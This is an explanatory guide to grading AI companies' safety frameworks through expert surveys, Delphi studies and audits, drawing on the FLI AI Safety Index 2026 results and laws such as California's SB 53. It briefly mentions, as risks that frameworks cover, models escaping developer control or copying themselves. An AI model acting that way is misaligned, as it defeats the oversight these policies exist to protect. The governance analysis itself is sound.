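# Surveys, Delphi studies and audits as methods for assessing AI developers' safety commitments

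## AI safety frameworks and the three ways to judge them from outside

An AI safety framework is a policy in which an advanced AI developer explains how it will keep the risks from its systems acceptable. These are mostly catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological or chemical weapon, carrying out a large cyberattack, or escaping its developer's control. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first framework in September 2023. At least eleven other companies have followed, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since written frameworks into their rules.

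Each company decides for itself what counts as "acceptable", because there is no universal standard. It also writes the policy and decides whether a model has passed its tests. Regulators, investors and the public therefore need a way to check the company's judgments. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes three methods: an expert survey, a Delphi study (in which experts grade, compare their reasons and grade again) and an audit. The three researchers, who work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argue that companies should not "grade their own homework" and want governments to do the grading eventually, with help from academia and civil society.

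### What a framework contains

Existing frameworks usually have four parts: risk identification, risk assessment, risk mitigation and risk governance. A commitment in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 shows why a company needs all four. As Alaga and colleagues summarise it, if a deployed model's capabilities are above "Medium", OpenAI should add safeguards that reduce the risk to "Medium".

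The rule depends on risk identification, in which the company works out how its systems could lead to a catastrophe and at what point the risk becomes unacceptable. Companies differ a good deal in which risks they include. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study from the organisation SaferAI, found that nine of twelve frameworks cover between two and four kinds of risk. Google DeepMind covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research. Cohere leaves out radiological and nuclear risks, as well as AI systems that act autonomously or copy themselves, because it considers research into them still immature. Meta's scenarios are unusually concrete. In one, a model breaks into a fully patched corporate network, from start to finish, with no human help.

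Risk assessment means gathering evidence about what a model can do. Developers rely mostly on model evaluations, which test for dangerous capabilities, and they decide in advance which results would count as a warning. Under OpenAI's rule, evaluations would place a model above or below "Medium". Some developers also try to measure what people can do with the model that they could not do without it, but Alaga and colleagues describe work linking test results to real-world capabilities as nascent.

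Under risk mitigation, the company lists the safeguards it will apply at each level of risk, along with "red lines" at which it must stop and make the system safe before continuing. METR, a non-profit that did much to popularise such policies, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that the earliest frameworks all had conditions for halting development and deployment. The wording is often loose. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies attach phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" to major decisions such as pausing.

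The remaining part is risk governance, which covers who decides, who checks the decision, and who outside the company is told about it. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five frameworks with international standards for risk management. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive jointly decide whether certain measures are sufficient. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group does this work and a board committee oversees it. Most of the five frameworks describe the resources these people get only vaguely or not at all. Ziosi and colleagues also found that companies often do not explain why they chose a given threshold, or how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. The second omission is a serious gap in a rule like OpenAI's, because a reader who does not know how results translate into harm cannot tell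 how much danger "Medium" permits.

### From one company's policy to a legal duty

*Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* explains that the British government encouraged companies to publish details of their safety policies before its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Anthropic published its framework in September 2023, OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

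At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Companies that had no framework yet agreed to publish one before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories, including Zhipu.ai from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

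*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces the full text of the commitments, which groups eight numbered promises under three outcomes. The first is effective risk management. Companies commit to assessing risks before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and in the extreme they do not develop or deploy a model if no safeguard can keep the risk below those thresholds. The second outcome is accountability, under which companies commit to following through on these promises and assigning people and resources to them. The third is transparency, except where releasing information would increase risk or expose commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit. The commitments are voluntary, and the text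 does not specify who would check them. Companies promise only to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing their risks and their adherence.

SaferAI counts twelve companies that have published safety frameworks: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. All but Magic and NVIDIA were among the original sixteen signatories, though by February 2025 the UK government had added further organisations to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Stelling and colleagues also name six signatories that had not published frameworks: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM and Samsung Electronics signed in Seoul but appear on neither list. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed and had not published frameworks.

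The law now requires some of these companies to have a framework. California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025 and in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a company must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework on ten topics, including risk thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and the risks from using its own models internally. It must review the framework every year and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. A company that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation,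 which only the state's Attorney General can seek.

The statute requires a company to describe how it sets thresholds but does not specify what they should be. A company with an undemanding framework will therefore comply more easily than one with a strict framework. Stelling and colleagues add that what would count as a violation remains legally unclear.

The European Union sets more detailed requirements for a framework's content. Its AI Act places obligations on providers of general-purpose AI that poses systemic risk. A provider can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets specified criteria for risk management.

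New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final one in March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Its thresholds for computing power and revenue match California's. Large developers must publish, implement and follow a framework, review it at least once a year and register with the state. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Penalties run to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amendments cut both figures to a tenth of the original, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. By November 2026 the state had opened its registration portal and, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, set up a research centre at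 Binghamton University that will help officials review the frameworks companies submit. Illinois has a similar law that takes effect at the same time and additionally requires independent audits.

### Why grade frameworks at all

Alaga and colleagues wrote before either American statute existed, when four companies had published frameworks. They expected these first attempts to have significant shortcomings, and thought graders might find them as peer reviewers find errors in a scientific paper. They hoped public grades would start a "race to the top" among companies that want to look responsible. They also wanted grades to inform the public, since most people cannot evaluate a technical policy themselves and a company may claim that its framework is better than it is. Finally, they argued that regulators should start learning how to assess frameworks because they would one day have to. That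 need arose sooner than the paper suggests, at least in New York.

It is harder to be confident about the hoped-for race to the top. It depends on companies caring about the grades, on the public regarding the graders as legitimate, and on what the graders can see, and most of them can see only a published text. Stelling and colleagues warn that public scoring may draw out strong commitments that companies make mainly for their reputation. The new penalties, by contrast, discourage detailed promises, which earn better grades but also give an Attorney General something definite to enforce. It is hard to say this early which pressure will be stronger.

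### Three questions behind one grade

One way to judge OpenAI's "Medium" rule is to ask whether the risk would stay acceptable if OpenAI always followed it. This is the framework's effectiveness, and it depends on whether "Medium" is low enough, whether the evaluations detect what they should, and which harms count. Alaga and colleagues use "catastrophic" for harms of at least 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in costs, whereas California's definition starts at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A framework could therefore be adequate by the academic definition without covering an accident that is catastrophic by California's.

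Another possible meaning is adherence, or whether OpenAI does what the rule demands. Judging adherence involves both checking the record and forecasting, because a company may not yet have built the model that would test a commitment. A grader who has to forecast can look at whether the commitment is feasible with the staff and money available, whether a particular person is responsible for it, and whether the product team can overrule that person. Sometimes the record alone is enough. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report such results.

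The third criterion is assurance, which is whether anyone outside the company can establish either of these things. This was easy in the xAI case because anyone could see that a publication was missing. Outsiders normally can't see whether a company ran its evaluations carefully or whether a safety officer's objection changed a decision.

The three questions can have any combination of answers. One company may follow a weak framework exactly, another may have an excellent framework but ignore it under commercial pressure, and a third may do everything right but publish too little for outsiders to confirm it. A single overall grade could hide these differences, since all three might get a C. For this reason, Alaga and colleagues spread the questions over seven criteria and recommend against a combined grade. In their rubric, which describes what earns each grade from A to F, the criteria for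 effectiveness are credibility and robustness. Those for adherence are feasibility, compliance and empowerment, and those for assurance are transparency and external scrutiny. In their example, a framework that fails both effectiveness criteria but gets top marks on the rest "would not be praiseworthy", although a simple average would make it look respectable.

Poor assurance also makes the other two grades less reliable. SaferAI scored the frameworks at face value and acknowledges that it may have underrated companies with strong internal practices but sparse documents, or overrated companies with detailed promises but poor follow-through. It says outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without independent audits.

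### Survey, Delphi study and audit

In an expert survey, specialists in AI safety and governance from governments, universities or civil society read the framework and grade it on each criterion without conferring. They may also give reasons for their grades and note any doubts. The organiser then averages the grades and can report how much they vary. A survey takes less time and money than the other two methods, but the experts see only what the company has chosen to publish.

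A Delphi study begins with the same kind of experts grading the same documents. The organiser then shows the panel its pooled grades and an anonymous summary of the reasons. The members discuss these in a workshop, and each may change their grades. They can repeat this until they agree, but they don't have to. Discussion lets an expert who has spotted a loophole tell the others, but it may also draw the panel towards the views of its most eminent member, whether or not that person has the best argument.

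In the type of audit that Alaga and colleagues describe, the company commissions an audit firm, an academic institution, a civil society organisation or a group of individual experts to assess its framework. The auditors see confidential information, usually under a non-disclosure agreement, and may interview key staff, read financial documents and watch safety tests. Unlike survey respondents, they can confer with one another and put questions to the company. An audit takes much longer than a survey and works only if the company cooperates.

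SaferAI did a desk assessment rather than a survey, Delphi study or audit. A small team of its own researchers scored the published documents against a checklist of 65 criteria and reviewed one another's scores.

### Reliability and validity

A grade from any of these methods can lack reliability or validity. Suppose a teacher marks thirty essays, and a colleague then marks the same essays without seeing the first set of marks. The marking is reliable if the two sets match and the first teacher would give the same marks again a month later. If both teachers have unknowingly been rewarding neat handwriting, their marks may still match, but they lack validity because they do not measure how well the pupils argue, which is what they are meant to measure. If the teachers' marks differ wildly, at least one of them cannot be measuring the quality of the argument.

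Two careful experts can grade the same safety framework differently because words like "robust" and "feasible" are open to interpretation, as Alaga and colleagues concede of their own criteria. Experts may also agree on the wrong grade because they all admire how well the framework is written.

An AI company's safety score depends heavily on what the grader measures. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, another project that rates AI companies, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they counted only explicit commitments in the frameworks, whereas other assessments also include things like safety research and model cards. Both sets of scores may be accurate for what they measure, but readers cannot tell from either which company is more likely to keep its promises.

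## Running an expert survey

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a well-documented example of an expert survey, in which seven experts graded nine AI companies in the summer of 2026. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, first published the index in 2024 and now publishes it twice a year. It hopes that making companies' practices comparable will create reputational pressure that offsets the temptation to put profit before safety.

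The index covers much more than safety frameworks. Its 37 indicators include military use of AI, whistleblower protection and performance on safety benchmarks. It is still a useful example because the organisers followed most of the steps that Alaga and colleagues recommend and published nearly everything except the individual grades.

### Choosing the experts

Alaga and colleagues advise organisers to recruit more than 20 participants if they can. Some graders are stricter than others, and the average of a large group depends less on who happens to be in it. The standard error measures this dependence and equals the standard deviation of the grades divided by the square root of the number of graders. If grades run from 0 for an F to 4 for an A and have a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error is about 0.30 with seven graders and 0.18 with twenty. This calculation assumes that the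 graders resemble a random draw from everyone qualified to grade. If they share a blind spot, their average will be wrong even when the standard error is small.

Twenty experts is a lot to ask for, because few people have the expertise and the work is slow. SaferAI counted twelve frameworks, and an expert who applied Alaga and colleagues' seven criteria to them would have to read all twelve and give 84 grades. The rubric also breaks the criteria down into 21 more detailed indicators. Grading these instead would take 252 grades, which is why Alaga and colleagues suggest grading only the criteria.

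Dividing the work among reviewers can save time. The Future of Life Institute assigned its reviewers to the domains they knew best, so fewer than seven people may have graded a given domain. This keeps comparisons between companies fair, since a strict reviewer grades all nine strictly. It makes comparisons between domains less reliable, because a domain may score badly partly because its reviewers were stricter. Dividing the work by company would be worse, since a company could then drop several places because of who graded it.

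The scarcity of experts also makes conflicts of interest harder to avoid, since many of the people who know these companies well have worked for them, taken their money or tested their models. To reduce this problem, the Future of Life Institute recruited panellists for its *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) mainly from universities, but one of the seven had previously been a visiting researcher at Google. The institute reports that it chose the 2026 panel for expertise and an absence of conflicts, and it publishes each member's name and affiliations.

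An organiser could go further by asking graders the questions that the institute already asks companies about their outside testers. These cover financial or governance ties to the company and material commercial dependence on it.

Strong opinions, like money, can sway a grader. One member of the 2026 panel, Sneha Revanur, founded an organisation that campaigns for AI regulation. Another, David Krueger, called the companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a statement that the Future of Life Institute published with the results. Such opinions don't prove that someone grades unfairly, and it would be hard to find an expert on AI safety who had none. But a panel may agree mainly because its members already had similar views, so it is worth recruiting a few people who are sceptical of the organiser's position.

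### Preparing the evidence

If each expert searched for evidence alone, their grades would partly reflect how well they searched. Staff at the Future of Life Institute therefore compiled "grading sheets", which take up 85 pages of the published report. For every indicator, the sheets contain a definition, the reason it matters and the evidence on each company, side by side. The staff followed the same search procedure for every company and preferred the companies' own documents to press reports. They stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026 and sent the sheets to the panel the same day.

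The sheet on dangerous-capability tests shows how uneven the evidence can be. For biological and chemical risks, the entry on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 lists five kinds of test, including attempts by nine biology experts and two chemistry experts to get dangerous help from the model. The entries for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral contain only "Not Mentioned".

Identical treatment can still be unfair to companies that work under different legal systems. American developers often publish voluntary commitments, whereas Chinese developers are subject more to binding regulations and official standards, some of which are still drafts. The institute added a summary of Chinese rules to each domain to help reviewers account for this difference. It also listed the relevant provisions of EU and American state law, but told reviewers to treat them as context, not as a rubric.

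Whoever compiles the sheets strongly influences the grades. Every grader sees the same mistakes in a sheet, so averaging their grades cannot remove the effect. The 2026 sheets are inconsistent in at least one place, listing DeepSeek's model as V4 under risk assessment and V3.2 under information sharing. An organiser can catch some errors by sending each company its own entry to correct before grading starts.

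### Wording the questions

Alaga and colleagues suggest one question for each criterion, with a short description and a list of its indicators. For compliance, for example, the expert would judge how likely the company is to keep its commitments, with a reminder to consider who is responsible for them, whether staff have an incentive to follow them, and whether anyone monitors and oversees the work. The expert picks a grade from A to F and may suggest improvements to the framework.

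A common mistake is to ask about two things in one question. For information sharing, the Future of Life Institute gives an A only to companies that disclose detailed safety information, cooperate fully with outside evaluators and publicly support stronger safety rules. A company earns a D if, among other things, its public messages discourage stronger oversight. It is unclear how to grade a company that publishes a great deal but lobbies against regulation. Two reviewers could agree on every fact about it and still give different grades because one cared more about disclosure and the other about lobbying. Asking about disclosure and lobbying separately would avoid this.

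The institute also lets reviewers decide how much each indicator counts. The current harms domain has nine indicators, ranging from benchmark scores to military use. Reviewers credited Anthropic with good benchmark results but criticised its "questionable military engagements", so its grade depends on how each reviewer balances the two. The institute acknowledges that this freedom makes grading less consistent. Fixing the weights in advance would make the grades easier to compare, but the organiser, who may know less than the experts, would then decide what matters most.

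The 2026 index made it optional for reviewers to give written reasons for their grades. There is a good case for requiring them, because a company can do little with a letter grade alone. For safety frameworks, OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. Reviewers objected that OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group, and found no clear decision-making authority on frontier safety at Google DeepMind. Neither company could have learned what to fix from its grade. Written reasons also let readers see when a grader has misunderstood something, although in a survey, unlike a Delphi study, nobody corrects the grader before the results are published.

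### Pooling the grades and reporting the spread

The Future of Life Institute combines its reviewers' grades by converting letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ and 4.0 for an A down to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domain scores with equal weight. Each reviewer gives a company at most six grades, one per domain. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the reviewers as assigning grades "across 37 indicators", which could be misread as 37 grades for each company.

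An average can hide disagreement. If half the panel gives a company an A and the other half an F, its average is a C, the same as if everyone had given it a C. Organisers should report the variance for each criterion as well as the average. The institute publishes averages and keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the experts agreed. Experts may grade more frankly if the companies can't see who gave them an F, but the institute could publish the standard deviation of the grades in each domain without naming anyone.

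Averaging across domains also obscures how a company did on its commitments, because only one of the six domains deals with safety frameworks. That domain's four indicators come from SaferAI. xAI came seventh overall but had the fifth-best grade for its framework, ahead of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which have not published one. The safety-framework grade is therefore a better starting point for judging commitments than the overall grade.

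### The results for summer 2026

The institute selected its nine companies using a public leaderboard of AI models as of 11 April 2026 and evidence that the companies were still investing in advanced systems. It also required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. The table lists the companies' results in order of overall score.

| Place | Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Answered questionnaire |
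|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ | Yes |
| 2 | OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| 3 | Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D | Yes |
| 4 | Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F | Yes |
| 5 | Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | F | Yes |
| 6 | Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | No |
| 7 | xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | No |
| 8 | DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | No |
| 9 | Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | No |

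These rankings come from the institute's report. Some press accounts get them wrong. *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns*, an article by the news agency AFP published by eNCA, swaps two companies, putting DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth.

The Future of Life Institute gives OpenAI a C in its results table but a C+ in the accompanying text. OpenAI scored 2.28 and a C+ starts at 2.3, so the table appears to round down. By the same rule, xAI missed a D- by 0.05. Whether differences this small are meaningful depends on how precise the scores are.

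Meta rose from sixth place in the previous edition (December 2025) to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Companies scored lowest on existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. No company scored above a D+ in this domain.

The most important finding about commitments is in the reviewers' comments, where they criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening or abandoning promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Anthropic still received the highest grade for its framework, a B-, partly because reviewers found its definitions, thresholds and descriptions of threats the most detailed. That grade is defensible for the document as a whole, but it doesn't show that the company had recently withdrawn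 one of its most important promises.

### Limits of the index, and Mistral's objection

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that, like SaferAI, it often cannot tell poor practices from a lack of disclosure, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. It leaves out some important practices, such as spending on securing model weights (the files that contain a trained model), because companies rarely publish the information. It also warns that the index may undervalue a company's safety culture, which is hard to document, and that its measures of current harm are probably too low.

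Another weakness is that two of the ten information-sharing indicators reward companies for cooperating or agreeing with the institute. One is whether the company answered the institute's questionnaire, and the other is whether it endorsed a statement the institute put forward in October 2025. The statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. A company could reject the ban and still have a serious safety programme, so readers who disagree with the institute about superintelligence have some reason to discount this part of the grade.

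Mistral, which came last, told AFP that the scheme does not suit the way it develops AI models, eNCA reported. Mistral makes open models, which users can download and modify. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told AFP that "we reached out many, many times" and that Mistral had not answered the questionnaire. Tegmark's complaint may be fair, but it does not address whether the indicators work for open models.

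Some indicators and questionnaire items don't work well for models that users can download. One indicator is whether a company prevents users from removing a model's safeguards by training it further, which is very hard once they have the model on their own computers. The questionnaire also includes a question about whether the company can return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, but nobody can recall copies that users have already downloaded.

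Mistral's objection explains its F for safety frameworks less well. A company can write a framework for open models, and Mistral promised in Seoul to publish one. Careful testing before release is arguably more important for open models, because a company cannot take them back. OpenAI told the institute that it had trained its own open model, gpt-oss, on biological and cyberattack tasks to estimate the worst that others might do with it. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also make open models and did badly, but their overall scores were more than twice Mistral's.

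### Questionnaires to the companies

The Future of Life Institute ran a second survey alongside the first to gather evidence for the seven reviewers. On 20 April 2026 it sent each of the nine companies a questionnaire about its own practices, and it added the answers to the reviewers' grading sheets. Five companies (56%) replied. The institute gives the number of questions as 35 in its description of the method and 34 in the appendix that reproduces them. In the appendix, 16 questions deal with whistleblowing, 6 with outside testing before release, 3 with the use of models inside the company, and 9 with safety practices and teams.

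Most of the questions are multiple choice, with room for comments. Companies may skip any question they find difficult or inconvenient, and they know that the institute will publish their answers in full. These rules make it easier to take part, but they also prevent the questionnaire from collecting confidential information.

The institute's questionnaire produced information that would have been hard to find elsewhere. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders had finished their safety tests only after many of its own teams were already using the model. OpenAI also said it had no written policy requiring it to tell an outside authority if a model exceeded the level of risk that its framework treats as unacceptable. When the institute asked how far each company had implemented its framework, Google DeepMind chose "fully implemented", Anthropic and Meta chose "substantially implemented", and OpenAI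 chose "in progress". Outsiders cannot check these answers about implementation, and the differences may reflect how strictly each company interprets the question as much as what it has done.

Candid answers can also expose a company to criticism. OpenAI's answer about the timing of its tests led to a public recommendation that it assess these risks before wide internal use. If OpenAI had skipped the question, reviewers would have had less to criticise. An organiser can weaken the incentive to skip questions by telling graders to treat a missing answer at least as harshly as an unfavourable one.

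Preparing a questionnaire takes as much care as preparing the evidence. The section on outside testing listed models that the companies had since replaced, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI and Google DeepMind answered about GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro instead. OpenAI's column in the published answers to another question contains a reply about Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model. The grading sheet has a different answer for OpenAI, so the error may not have affected its grade.

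### Surveys of expert opinion and of staff

Another type of survey asks experts what AI companies should do. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett and colleagues (2023) invited 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 (55%) replied. They rated their agreement with 50 statements about good practice. For each of several practices, including risk assessments before deployment and audits by outsiders, 98% agreed at least somewhat that companies should adopt it. Alaga and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the earlier survey, call the level of agreement remarkably high.

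These results can help someone decide what to put in a rubric, but they do not measure any company's performance. An expert may think outside audits are essential without knowing whether Google DeepMind has had one. Alaga and colleagues point out that agreement among experts is fairly weak evidence that a practice works, because the experts may share biases.

A survey of a company's own staff could reveal things that outside experts and official answers cannot, such as whether a safety team feels able to delay a product. Some respondents to Schuett and colleagues' survey worked at AI companies, but they responded to statements about what companies in general should do, so the results do not show what happened at any particular employer.

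The Future of Life Institute did not survey employees either. To judge whether staff feel safe raising concerns, its reviewers relied on leaders' behaviour, third-party evidence and past incidents. Such evidence favours companies whose problems have stayed out of the news. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower. The lack of reports might mean there was no retaliation or that nobody dared to complain.

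Anyone who commissions a staff survey should have an outside body run it and not pass individual answers to the employer. They should also publish how many employees were invited and how many replied, broken down by type of work if the groups are large enough to protect people's identities. A response rate of 60% across the company would be misleading if only a tenth of the safety team had answered.

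### What non-response does to a grade

Missing answers matter most when the people who don't reply differ from those who do. In the survey by Schuett and colleagues, 98% agreement means about 50 of the 51 respondents agreed. If all 41 people who did not reply had disagreed, agreement among the 92 would have been 54%. If they had all agreed, it would have been 99%. The true figure is probably much nearer the top of that range, but the replies alone cannot prove it. The same problem arises when experts decline to join a grading panel. If those who accept are mostly people already worried about AI companies, the grades will be lower than a full panel would have given.

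When a company doesn't answer a questionnaire, the graders have less evidence. In the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, the five companies that replied all ranked above the four that didn't. This ranking alone doesn't show that replying improves a company's grade, since companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer and also deserve better grades. But replying has some automatic effect, because the institute counts participation as a separate indicator.

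Suppose a reviewer weights the ten information-sharing indicators equally and, on one of them, gives 4 points for answering the questionnaire and none for not answering. By this rough calculation, a company that didn't answer would score 0.4 points lower in that domain and about 0.07 points lower overall. That is too little to explain why Mistral finished so far behind Anthropic, but it is more than the 0.01-point gap between Z.ai, which answered, and Alibaba Cloud, which did not.

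A company can also reply but leave out much of what the organiser wanted to know. Google DeepMind and Z.ai both skipped the whistleblowing section by stating that nothing had changed since the previous year. Only three of the nine companies therefore gave new answers to that section, which makes up nearly half of the questionnaire. The overall response rate of 56% overstates the response to that section, so an organiser should report how many companies answered each question.

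Graders can handle a company that does not answer the questionnaire in several ways. They can fail it on everything they cannot confirm, which pressures companies to take part but confuses secrecy with danger. They can grade it on public evidence alone, which is more lenient but may reward a company for hiding bad news. The most informative option is to grade every company twice, first on public documents and then with the questionnaire added. All nine companies are graded on the same basis in the first round, and the difference between the two rounds shows how much each company's answers changed the experts' minds.

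## Running a Delphi study

In a Delphi study, if an expert overlooks an exception on page 14 of a safety framework, other panelists can point it out between rounds, and the expert can change the grade. In a survey, the mistaken grade would be included in the average.

The method comes from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. In the early 1950s, Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-sized bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, the panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, which narrowed to 167 to 360 after further questionnaires. RAND kept the report secret for ten years.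 In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963), Dalkey and Helmer wrote that the method's purpose was to obtain "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts".

The panel's highest answer was at first 100 times the lowest, and by the end about twice the lowest. But nobody could check whether the right number was near that range. Experts who grade safety frameworks can't check their answers either, so it matters a good deal whether panel members agree because they learned something or because they gave in to the group.

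### The parts of the method

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, name four necessary features of a Delphi study: anonymity, repeated rounds, controlled feedback and statistical pooling. These features are meant to correct problems with committees. Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, complained that the person who talks most sways the group, although how much someone talks has very little to do with how much they know. He added that much of the conversation serves the members' own interests, and that people tend to conform.

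In a Delphi study, panel members fill in a questionnaire privately, so nobody has to contradict a famous colleague in public. When they answer it again, they can change their minds without losing face. The organiser controls what members communicate to each other, which keeps out most irrelevant talk. The organiser takes the mean or median of the last round as the panel's answer, so members don't have to agree on a common position, and a lone dissenter's answer is still counted.

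RAND's original procedure was more elaborate than most later ones. In the first round, which was open, the experts said which issues mattered. The organiser then turned these into a questionnaire, and in later rounds anyone whose answer fell outside the middle half of the panel's answers had to defend or revise it. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes four questionnaires of this kind. An organiser who already has a rubric can skip the open round, but it may still be worth asking the panel once what the rubric leaves out, since Alaga and colleagues say that their seven criteria are unlikely to be exhaustive.

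### What a workshop costs in anonymity

Alaga and colleagues propose a version for safety frameworks that adds a meeting between the two surveys. Suppose one expert gives a framework a C for external scrutiny because it mentions outside reviewers, and another gives it an E because the company only says it "may" invite them. Both explain their grades in the first survey, and the first expert learns of the "may" wording from an anonymous summary of the responses. The panel then meets to discuss the grades before everyone fills in the survey again. The final report records where the panel agreed and disagreed, and its overall view of the framework.

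This design, with a workshop between two private surveys, is closer to the nominal group technique, or "estimate-talk-estimate", in which people judge alone, talk, and judge alone again. Talking helps when experts have read a sentence differently, because someone can open the document and quickly settle the matter. The drawback is that members find out who thinks what. In a purely written study, a junior researcher can give an F to a company whose former employee is also on the panel, and neither has to learn how the other graded it. Defending that F in a workshop would reveal who gave it, and a researcher who hopes to test the company's models next year may prefer to stay silent. Members still give their final grades privately in the second survey, but the discussion that influenced those grades was open to the whole panel.

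The evidence is mixed on whether the benefits of talking outweigh its drawbacks. Among the studies that Rowe and Wright cite, two found the nominal group technique more accurate than a written Delphi, three found no notable difference, and one found the written version more accurate. Rowe and Wright conclude that there is no compelling case for holding a meeting, and that a written Delphi is cheaper because participants don't have to be in the same place at the same time. Alaga and colleagues worry that scheduling a workshop will lower the response rate.

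One of Dalkey's experiments comes especially close to the proposed sequence. He had 23 people answer 20 factual questions alone, showed them the median and spread of the group's answers, and had them answer again. They then discussed the questions in groups of two or three and answered a third time. After the written feedback, the group's median was more accurate on 8 questions and less accurate on 4. After the discussion, it improved on 9 and got worse on 8, so most of the net gain came from the written feedback. But these people had no documents to consult when they discussed questions like how many telephones there were in Africa in 1965. Discussing what a framework commits a company to should work better, because participants can check the text.

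An organiser can keep much of the benefit of a workshop without giving up all the anonymity. Participants can hold the workshop in writing, under pseudonyms. Alternatively, the facilitator can present the anonymous reasons and restrict the discussion to what the framework says, leaving the grades for the private survey afterwards. Neither method fully protects anonymity, because the field is small and experts may recognise one another's favourite arguments.

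### Choosing the panel and the feedback

Rowe and Wright recommend a panel of 5 to 20 experts with different kinds of knowledge. This is fewer than the 20 or more that Alaga and colleagues want for a survey, because each extra panel member adds to what the others must read between rounds. There is little evidence for any particular number. One experiment compared panels of 5, 7, 9 and 11, another compared panels of 3, 7 and 11, and neither found a clear difference in accuracy. But Dalkey found that the error of the group's median kept falling as he enlarged his groups to 29.

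Members' knowledge of the subject they are grading probably matters more. In a 1971 experiment that Rowe and Wright describe, staff at a computing company and naval personnel estimated facts from their own field and from outside it. Their accuracy rose over the rounds on familiar topics and fell on unfamiliar ones. An expert in biological weapons may therefore make a grade for corporate oversight less accurate by revising it to match the panel. A Delphi organiser should recruit experts and prepare their evidence as carefully as for a survey, but should also let members leave a criterion blank.

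The feedback needs the most thought. Many studies send the panel only the median and the spread, from which members can see that their answers are unusual but not whether they are wrong. In 1996, Rowe and Wright compared three groups: one answered again without feedback, one saw the averages, and one saw the other members' reasons but no averages. Those who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often than the others, but their changes tended to be towards the right answer, and their accuracy improved most. Rowe and Wright nevertheless recommend sending both the average and everyone's reasons, because in an older study this combination did better than averages alone. Their own experiment would also justify leaving the average out, at least in the first round of feedback.

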